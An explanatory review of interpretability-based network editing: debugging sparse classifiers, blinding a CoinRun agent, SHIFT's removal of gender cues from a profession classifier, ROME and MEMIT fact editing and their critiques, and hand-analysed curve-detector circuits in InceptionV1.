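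Wong and colleagues checked this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had flagged. The sparse model then classified 74% of them as non-toxic. Refitting a layer makes a new model, whose faults may not exist in the original. But the original model, the standard Debiased-BERT, had this fault too, and classified 62% of the comments as non-toxic after the same addition.

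They also edited photographs by hand, much as in the activation atlas paper. Crowd workers had described one feature that supports the class "snorkel" as water, and adding water to pictures of other things made the sparse model classify them as "snorkel". Adding a chain-link fence made it classify pictures as "ballplayer".

The one change they made to the network itself was smaller than the word "debugging" suggests. For a misclassified image, they scored each feature by how much more it contributed to the predicted class p than to the correct class l:

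γᵢ = (W_pi − W_li) × fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation and the W's are its weights for the two classes. In a made-up example, a feature for red tips has an activation of 2, a weight of 0.9 for "maracas" and a weight of 0.1 for the correct class, so it adds 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 to the score of "maracas" relative to the correct class. If "maracas" leads by 1.2, setting the feature to zero puts the correct class 0.4 ahead.

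Setting the highest-scoring feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's mistakes and 26% of the adversarially trained network's, or 5,673 images. The researchers chose the feature separately for each image and needed the correct label to do so, so these figures don't measure gains in accuracy. Permanently deleting the red-tips feature would also affect every image of a real maraca.

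The crowd workers' answers suggest that the errors often happened because the last layer gave too much weight to a pattern that really was in the image. Shown a misclassified image without its labels, the workers said that the responsible feature's pattern was present 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

### Blinding a game-playing agent

A permanent deletion needs a different test. The network should lose the intended ability and keep the others. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Understanding RL Vision* on an agent they had trained to play CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The agent's network receives a small picture of the screen and outputs a move and an estimate of the agent's chance of success.

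The researchers used attribution to find which activations in one layer raised or lowered that estimate, then grouped the layer's channels into a few directions that seemed to correspond to objects. To blind the agent to an object with direction v, they changed the next layer's weights so that it receives, in place of each activation vector a,

a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) v

This subtracts the part of a that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Each direction nearly matched a single channel, so the edit was almost the same as disconnecting one of the 32 channels. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, broken down by the object that stopped it.

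| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly increased the kind of failure expected from the feature's label. This is good evidence that the labels were roughly correct, since removing a mislabelled direction would have caused different failures. Blinding the agent to left-moving enemies also made it collide more often with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

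The last row shows how incomplete the deletion was. If the edit had left the agent unable to detect buzzsaws, its failure rate should have risen about as much as it did when they were invisible, but it rose less than two fifths as much. Repeating the edit brought the rise to about half, and the researchers could go no further without harming the agent's other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

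They also found that interpretable features depended on varied training. Two researchers rated the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were rating. Even in the well-trained agent, only one of the five convolutional layers was easy to interpret.

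### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used deletion to improve a classifier, unlike the CoinRun edits, which were meant to make the agent worse. They call their method SHIFT. They trained the classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses only. Gender predicts profession perfectly in that data, so the classifier can fit the labels by learning either one. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

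The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The candidate features came from sparse autoencoders. The researchers used attribution to estimate the effect of deleting each feature, averaging the gradient over ten points between zero and the activation's actual value to make the estimate more accurate. This left 67 features that substantially affected the classifier's answers.

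A person then examined the texts that activated each feature most and the words whose probabilities changed most when that feature was removed. These texts came from a general collection, so the person needed no further biographies. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier again on the same biased data.

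The table compares SHIFT with other approaches, in percent. The gender column shows how often the answer matches the person's gender, and 50 would mean the answer is unrelated to gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
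| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck lets the classifier use only the similarity between a biography's representation and a list of named concepts. In two other rows, a computer chose what to delete by using balanced data, which SHIFT never used. Human judgement did as well as the computer's choice of features on average, and better for the worst group. The researchers had also planned to select neurons by hand, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

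After retraining on biased data, the classifier's predictions matched gender slightly less often. Retraining could have undone the edit, because any remaining information about gender would again have predicted the labels. The classifier therefore probably had little usable information about gender left.

### Deleting the pronouns instead

A later replication, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, showed how easy this task was. Ten of the 55 deleted features came from the embedding, the model's first step, which gives each token a vector regardless of context. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy therefore came from features that could do little more than recognise particular words.

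The replicators then tried a much simpler method, removing pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training classifiers on the biased data. A classifier that read an early layer of Pythia-70M reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. One that read the layer Marks and colleagues had used reached only 86.5%. With a different model, a classifier that read only the embedding reached 92.7%.

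They reasonably take these results as a criticism of the dataset and not of SHIFT. Someone can delete pronouns only after realising that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal a cue they did not suspect. But the biographies are a weak test of this advantage, because anyone who knew that all the nurses in the training data were women would suspect gender.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a 1.7% increase in SHIFT's profession accuracy on the same biographies, using autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), deleting features reduced stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B, a model over a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M. The model could still recognise demographic groups, but the best way to choose the features depended on the bias. The replicators mention promising results on more complex data by Karvonen and colleagues and by Casademunt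 and colleagues, but consider those settings still fairly artificial. They know of no attempt to separate concepts that matter more for safety, such as doing what a person wants and doing what merely looks good to that person.

### How a deletion can go wrong

All these edits depend on labels, which can be incomplete. The CoinRun direction that responds to coins also responds to a white square in the corner of the screen that indicates the character is running right at full speed. Deleting the "coin" direction would therefore also remove some information about speed. Coarser edits have the same problem. For example, switching off CLIP's text-reading heads also made CLIP worse at reading.

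Attribution can also mislead when two cues occur together. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the agent's estimate should rise by two points when the end comes into view. Hilton and colleagues point out that the network could add one point for each cue, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both versions behave the same in ordinary levels, but deleting the coin feature would lower the estimate by one point in the first and three in the second.

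Even when a feature is labeled correctly, a person still has to decide whether the model should use it. Wong and colleagues' crowd workers marked a pattern as spurious if it belonged to an object's surroundings. By that rule, water is a spurious cue for a snorkel, even though it is reasonable evidence for one. In the biographies, a feature for "she" is easy to reject, but a feature for mentions of family life would be harder to judge because it might reflect gender, profession or both.

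### Better data, or more reading

If balanced data exist, training on them is hard to beat. The project page for *Sparse Feature Circuits* claims that SHIFT performs as well as training on a balanced dataset. This is true of average accuracy after retraining, but accuracy on the worst group was still about three points lower. Training on balanced data also doesn't require autoencoders or a person to read 67 features. An engineer would want to know how many male nurses and female professors someone could find and label in the time it takes to read those features.

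Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where such examples are unavailable, for instance because each class comes from a different source. Retraining can also fail unnoticed, as it did with Debiased-BERT, where reading the sparse layer exposed the failure. The lists may therefore be at least as useful for checking a repair as for making one.

The amount a person has to read grows at different rates in the two methods. A sparse ImageNet layer with 20 features per class has 20,000 links between features and classes. It has at most 2,048 distinct features to label, but a person has to judge every link, because a feature can be proper evidence for one class and not for another. Wong and colleagues paid five workers seven cents each to judge one feature in two classes. At that rate, judging all 20,000 links would cost at least $3,500. A company could afford that, but crowd workers may not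 be able to judge classes that require specialist knowledge.

With SHIFT, the number of features a person must read depends on how many affect the behaviour, not on the size of the dictionary, and one gender feature could matter for many professions. However, a more complete account of the behaviour requires a longer list. For one grammatical task in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of parts manageable. The 86 that remained accounted for only 21% of the model's performance on the task, and some of them were autoencoder errors, which nobody can interpret.

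## Rewriting a single fact in a language model

Replacing one fact with another requires a more detailed account of how the network stores facts than deleting a feature does, since deletion only removes information. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for where a language model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, then changed a single weight matrix so that the model would place it in Paris. The editing method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

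They used two transformers, GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. As in CLIP's vision transformers, attention heads move information between tokens, but here a token receives information only from earlier tokens. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the MLP both add their output to the vector.

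### Tracing a fact through the layers

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every token's vector at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", before the first layer. The model then usually gets the answer wrong.
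3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one vector, at one token and one layer, with its saved value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The restored vector's indirect effect is

P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 1%, and restoring one vector raises it to 41%. That vector has an indirect effect of 40 percentage points, so it probably carries much of the information that the noise destroyed.

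Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector for the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, and this effect was the new finding. Restoring vectors near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, also had strong effects, but this was less surprising because the model is about to give its answer there.

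Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of the MLPs or only those of the attention heads. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they restored a vector but held the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect. This suggests that these vectors act through the MLPs above them.

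From this, the researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add stored facts about it, and that attention in later layers then copies these facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

The tracing locates a fact less precisely than the edit that follows it changes one. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post, points out that the tracing restores ten layers at a time and finds facts spread over several consecutive MLPs, whereas ROME edits only one MLP. The tracing results also vary considerably between prompts.

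### Writing a new value for one key

Inside an MLP, a weight matrix W turns a long vector of neuron activations, k, into the output Wk. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a store of keys and values. The key k identifies a subject, and the value Wk carries its properties. To edit a fact, they look for a matrix Ŵ that gives the subject's key a new value exactly, while changing the values of existing keys as little as possible. The solution is

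Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k\* is the subject's key. The researchers average the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that precede it.
- v\* is the new value. A gradient search finds an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
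- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. It records which directions those keys tend to take, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the correction to the old value, v\* − Wk\*, divided by a number that gives it the right size.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

The update is "rank-one" because it moves every key's value along the same direction, Λ, though by different amounts.

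As a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so each key's initial value is the key itself. Changing the value of the key (1, 0) to (0, 1) requires the correction Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), with a divisor of 1. The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

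The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) lies between the two, so its value changes by 0.6 times the correction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle can therefore disturb facts about other subjects whose keys point in a similar direction, much as overlapping features interfere with each other.

The matrix C reduces this disturbance along directions that many keys share. If the edited key is (0.6, 0.8) and C is the identity, the key (1, 0) receives 0.6 of the correction. If existing keys vary more along the first axis, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, (1, 0) receives only 0.21 of it, but (0, 1), which lies along the rarer direction, receives 1.10 instead of 0.8.

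### How well single edits worked

Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They made one edit at a time and calculated three scores:

- Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- Generalisation is the same measure for reworded prompts.
- Specificity is how often the old answer stays ahead for similar subjects, for which it is still correct.

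The table compares ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight can change, and MEND, which trains a second network to predict useful weight changes.

| Model | Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
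| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Limited fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Every method could make the model prefer the new answer, but only ROME did so for reworded prompts while mostly leaving answers about similar subjects unchanged. After ROME's edit to Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine but continued to describe the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer.

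These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, and ranking two answers is easier for a model than writing a good one. Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

### From one fact to ten thousand

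ROME changes one fact at a time, and its makers intended it as a research tool. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, adapted it for large batches. Their method, MEMIT, calculates this change to the weight matrix in each of several layers:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here the columns of K₁ are the new keys, R holds the correction each key needs, and C₀ is a weighted version of C. The edit no longer has to produce the new values exactly. In the two-dimensional case, with C₀ equal to the identity, the key (1, 0) would get the value (0.5, 0.5), halfway between its old and new values. A larger C₀ keeps values closer to the old ones. In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads the correction over layers 3 to 8, with each layer making about a sixth of it.

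After 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, GPT-J scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalisation and 73.7% for specificity. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, GPT-J scored about 50% on all three measures, roughly what it would score by choosing between the two answers at random. ROME's performance had begun to degrade by 32 edits.

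MEMIT took over seven hours to make the 10,000 edits, compared with about half an hour for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning scored slightly higher on efficacy, but the resulting model produced very repetitive text.

### Tracing does not show which layer to edit

Meng and colleagues had also tried ROME at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where the average tracing effects were also strong. They took this match as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

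Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked at individual facts instead of averages. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the location matters, an edit should work better in a layer where tracing finds the fact. The researchers measured an edit's success as a share of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability:

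(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, edit success was slightly negatively correlated with the tracing effect (−0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found much the same when they scored reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or edited with fine-tuning. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where location might matter more. The edit most similar to tracing made the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even there, the tracing effect explained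 only about 3% more of the variation.

ROME's original hypothesis can explain part of this. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. If so, an edit can succeed in a middle layer that does not hold the old fact. But the conjecture does not explain why ROME also works, at least on the edited prompt, at layer 1 or layer 25.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers across many others. They still consider tracing useful because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. In their view, tracing measures where the model carries a fact, which may not be the best place to change it.

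### What a successful edit is evidence for

ROME's formula helps explain why the location matters so little. The update subtracts whatever W used to output for the key and adds the new value in its place. It can do this for any W that receives the key, even a random matrix. For the edit to work, the key has to distinguish the subject from others and later layers have to respond to the new value, but W doesn't need to have held the old fact.

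*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a layer can appear to store a fact when it plays no part in recalling it. Suppose an MLP has two activations, a and b, and its output depends only on b. The pair (a, b) is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. Since b is zero for both, the layer cannot affect which city the model names. Replacing the Eiffel Tower's whole activation with the Colosseum's changes only a, so the output stays the same.

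Now suppose a researcher replaces only the part of the activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The Eiffel Tower's activation becomes (0, −1). The output changes because the replacement has used a difference in a to set b to −1, switching on a pathway that was dormant before. The researcher could still mistake the diagonal for the direction that encodes the city, since the activation along it differs between the two landmarks and changing it changes the answer.

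Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 XL. Changing the activation along one of them could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, but replacing the MLP's whole activation had almost no effect. Changing the activation along the direction also stopped working when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. They then showed that ROME's edits are roughly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, and therefore expect these edits to work in many layers whether or not those layers store the fact. On a different task, they found an effective direction even after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers.

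A successful edit might still be evidence of where a model stores something if the same edit works less well elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this comparison on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same method often had no noticeable effect on random heads.

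However, the simple correction was far from the best available. When Wang and Veitch trained the most effective correction they could find for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen ones. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads also matched training with no restriction on heads. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. ROME edits facts, not truthfulness, but it also finds its new value by gradient search, so it resembles the trained corrections more than the simple one.

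ROME's results therefore show that the vector at the subject's last token is a good place to control the model's output about that subject, and that later layers use this vector. They are weak evidence for the ROME paper's broader claim that the fact was stored in the edited matrix.

### When the model has to write the answer itself

ROME's high scores also depended on lenient tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to correct their wrong answers. Six editing methods averaged about 96% under the usual tests. The average was 38.5% when Llama 2 had to answer as it would in normal use.

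That average understates ROME's score because two of the six methods scored 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored between 55.5% and 69.1%, depending on the model. On CounterFact, which has simpler prompts, it scored between 83.6% and 87.7% under the same realistic conditions.

Yang and colleagues changed the test one step at a time to find out what had inflated the earlier scores, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above. The figures are percentages.

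| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Prompt includes instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Answer continues until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

In the usual test, the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct earlier tokens. If it gets someone's first name wrong, it still receives the right one before predicting the surname. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses whatever the model would have written next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then wrongly added that it ends at noon on April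 2nd.

An edit can also work for one wording of a fact but not another. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts using questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" After a successful edit, the model still failed about 70% of the time to give the new answer when completing the corresponding statement, "The architect of Villa Kampen is".

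### Damage from repeated edits

A model in regular use would need many corrections, and each rank-one update slightly disturbs the others. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit changed the value of the key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). A second edit could restore that key's original value, (0.6, 0.8). But the two keys overlap, so this would also change the value of (1, 0) from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64) and partly undo the first edit.

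Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J up to 1,000 times in succession, using four random samples of CounterFact. At first, nearly all of ROME's new edits succeeded, but specificity fell steadily and the models slowly lost earlier edits. They also got gradually worse at ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose almost all the earlier edits and fail at the ordinary tasks. New edits also began to fail. These "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits, on average. MEMIT also declined gradually and then suddenly.

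Some of the sudden collapse may have come from ROME's code, which calculated keys inconsistently. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version, but after 1,000 successive edits, all three models still answered only 0.1% of the edited questions correctly. With MEMIT, they answered no more than 0.2% correctly. Both methods also changed almost all of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

Fine-tuning kept between 23% and 53% of its edits but destroyed most unrelated knowledge. GRACE, which stores new facts in a separate module and leaves the original weights unchanged, preserved all the unrelated answers but answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly.

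MEMIT was designed to make edits in batches, and in Llama 3 it did best when all the facts were edited at once. Even so, no method reached 30% on 1,000 edits, whatever the batch size. This is much worse than MEMIT's earlier result with 10,000 facts in GPT-J, but the models, facts and tests were different, and the Llama 3 test required a complete written answer. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20 facts, MEMIT's first batch of edits worked well initially, then deteriorated sharply as later batches were added.

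One later method, AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025), is meant to limit this damage by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the weights. Yang and colleagues cite it but did not test it.

### Facts that should have changed too

Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, which found that editing one fact in a language model often fails to change others that logically depend on it. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might not place it in France, or might still list it among Seattle's landmarks.

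ROME's design makes some of these failures likely. It changes the value for the key "Space Needle", but a question about Seattle's landmarks starts from a different subject and so uses a different key. Limiting the edit to one key protects unrelated facts but also leaves related ones out of date. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each edit works in only one direction. MEMIT similarly needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

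This limits both ROME's practical use and what it can show about understanding. A person who learns that a building has moved can work out many consequences, whereas the edit changes what the model retrieves when the building's name appears in its input. The explanation behind ROME covers that retrieval, but not how the model combines facts.

The largest model in these experiments was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and the largest number of edits was 10,000, made in one batch. The tests with freely written answers used models of at most 8 billion parameters. These experiments don't show how editing would work in the much larger models that companies offer in 2026. Someone who only needs such a model to use a new fact can put the fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Yang and colleagues did not test this but accept that it may work better for answering questions.

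## Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Rebuilding a computation by hand is a harder test of understanding than editing a fact, because the person doing it has to supply every weight. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this for ten InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curves. Their work is one of the two reverse-engineering results on Casper's list.

The group had already spent months on the simpler question of whether the neurons detect curves at all. According to Olah and colleagues, some researchers took it for granted that neurons are meaningful, while others thought that image networks respond mainly to texture. Curves were a good test case because most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and a curve is only a little more complicated than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels for a person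 to trace every connection back to the input.

### Do the neurons detect curves?

All ten neurons are in module 3b. Each responds most strongly to a curve in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and less strongly as the curve turns away from that orientation. The network learned to detect curves even though its training only rewarded it for sorting photographs into classes.

The group studied 3b:379, one of the ten, in most detail. It fires in 11% of cases across ImageNet, usually only weakly. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. This makes a second, equally strong trigger unlikely, but the neuron could still respond weakly to something else.

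The researchers therefore looked at photographs from the whole range of activations. Clear curves in the expected orientation activated the neuron most strongly, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned activated it more weakly. Straight lines left it close to its threshold, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees inhibited it most.

Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous module by its weight to the neuron and visualised the result, which showed that the neuron was responding to the curves in the pictures. This attribution is nearly exact because a neuron's input is a weighted sum. The one approximation, which Olah and colleagues acknowledge, is ignoring a step between the two modules that sets negative values to zero.

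Nick Cammarata then sorted over 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and pictures with no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly each picture had activated the neuron. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but the neuron also fired for many pictures where he saw no curve. Attribution revealed faint curves in many of these, and the researchers suggest that the neuron is better than a person at detecting them.

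That may overestimate the neuron. After hundreds of pictures, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion. The attribution came from the same weights whose meaning was in question, so it was not an independent check. Having a second person label the same pictures would have been a better one.

Weak activations are so common that they greatly outnumber strong ones, and most of the pictures labelled as curves are also in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and to how rare clear curves are. They argue that a strong activation matters more to later layers than a weak one, and so weight each activation by its size:

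contribution of activation a = a × (probability of a)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pictures each produce an activation of 10, and five each produce an activation of 400. The weak activations add 1,000 to the total and the strong ones add 2,000, although the weak ones are 20 times as common. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's activity. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, but that is a lot to explain this way.

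### Testing the neurons with drawings

Photographs are not labelled with the radius and orientation of every curve, so the researchers drew curves themselves. Some simple drawings raised the neurons' activation up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The neurons responded to curves of many sizes, and colour made little difference.

The researchers also tested whether any shape with the right orientation would excite the neurons. A sharp corner excited a neuron somewhat when one of its sides lined up with part of the preferred curve. The response grew as they made the corner rounder, as expected of a curve detector.

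To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of them. As each photograph turned, that neuron's response faded and the response of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The experiments with drawings and rotated photographs are better evidence than the hand labels, because the researchers controlled what changed.

The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes changed a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The researchers had varied only two properties of the curve, so they expected an attacker who could change every pixel to find worse cases. "Curve detector" therefore describes the neuron's usual behavior well, but it doesn't precisely predict the response to a particular curve.

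They also could not explain why the neurons respond to short lines at right angles to the curve. This might help the network recognise wheels with spokes or clock faces with markings, or it might just be a side effect of how earlier layers detect lines.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

The network builds its curve detectors in stages. Many neurons in the first layer are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle and position. The second layer combines these into edge detectors that are less sensitive to the edge's exact position and to which side is darker. The third layer contains line detectors and tiny curve detectors, which module 3a combines into early curve detectors. Module 3b combines those with line detectors to form the ten curve detectors.

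Olah and colleagues describe the last of these steps. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The later detector's activation therefore increases when an early detector responds to a suitably oriented piece of curve at any point on the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc.

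The negative weights matter because the detectors in 3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. In an invented example, a 3a detector outputs 1 for its preferred curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, and the later detector adds up these outputs at five points along the arc. The table shows the later detector's output with and without the negative weights.

| Curve in the picture | Positive weights only | Positive and negative weights |
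|---|---|---|
| Preferred orientation | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 4 |
| Opposite orientation | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | 5 × 0.2 − 5 × 1 = −4, which becomes 0 |

Subtracting the opposite detectors' output removes the false response. The real detectors in 3b lack the weak second response found in those in 3a.

This account covers the large weights. Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of the many small ones. Each may matter little, but together they could affect how the neuron responds to photographs.

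### Why symmetry saves so much work

A person would struggle to understand 50,000 weights one at a time. The curve circuit is manageable because much of it consists of rotated copies. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this symmetry with the equation

f(gx) = g f(x)

Here x is a picture, f(x) is the list of the ten neurons' responses, and g is a rotation. On the left, g rotates the picture, while on the right it moves each response to the neuron for the next orientation. If the ten orientations were evenly spaced, a curve that excites the first neuron would excite the second after being rotated by 36 degrees.

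The weights rotate in the same way, so the grid between two detectors depends mainly on the angle between their preferred curves. If ten early detectors feed ten later ones, there are 100 grids, or 2,500 weights. With perfect symmetry, the ten grids leading to one later neuron determine all the others, so a person has to understand only 250 weights. If the grid for a clockwise difference, such as 36 degrees, is also the mirror image of the grid for the same difference anticlockwise, then six grids, or 150 weights, are enough.

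The whole circuit can be reduced about fifty-fold, from 50,000 parameters to the equivalent of about 1,000. Rotation of the ten final neurons accounts for only part of this reduction. The rest presumably comes from repetition in the earlier layers, where, for example, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights.

Convolution also reduces the work, even before anyone looks for rotations, because researchers can study one neuron instead of what might otherwise be tens of thousands of copies at different positions. Olah and colleagues consider this one of their main advantages over neuroscientists.

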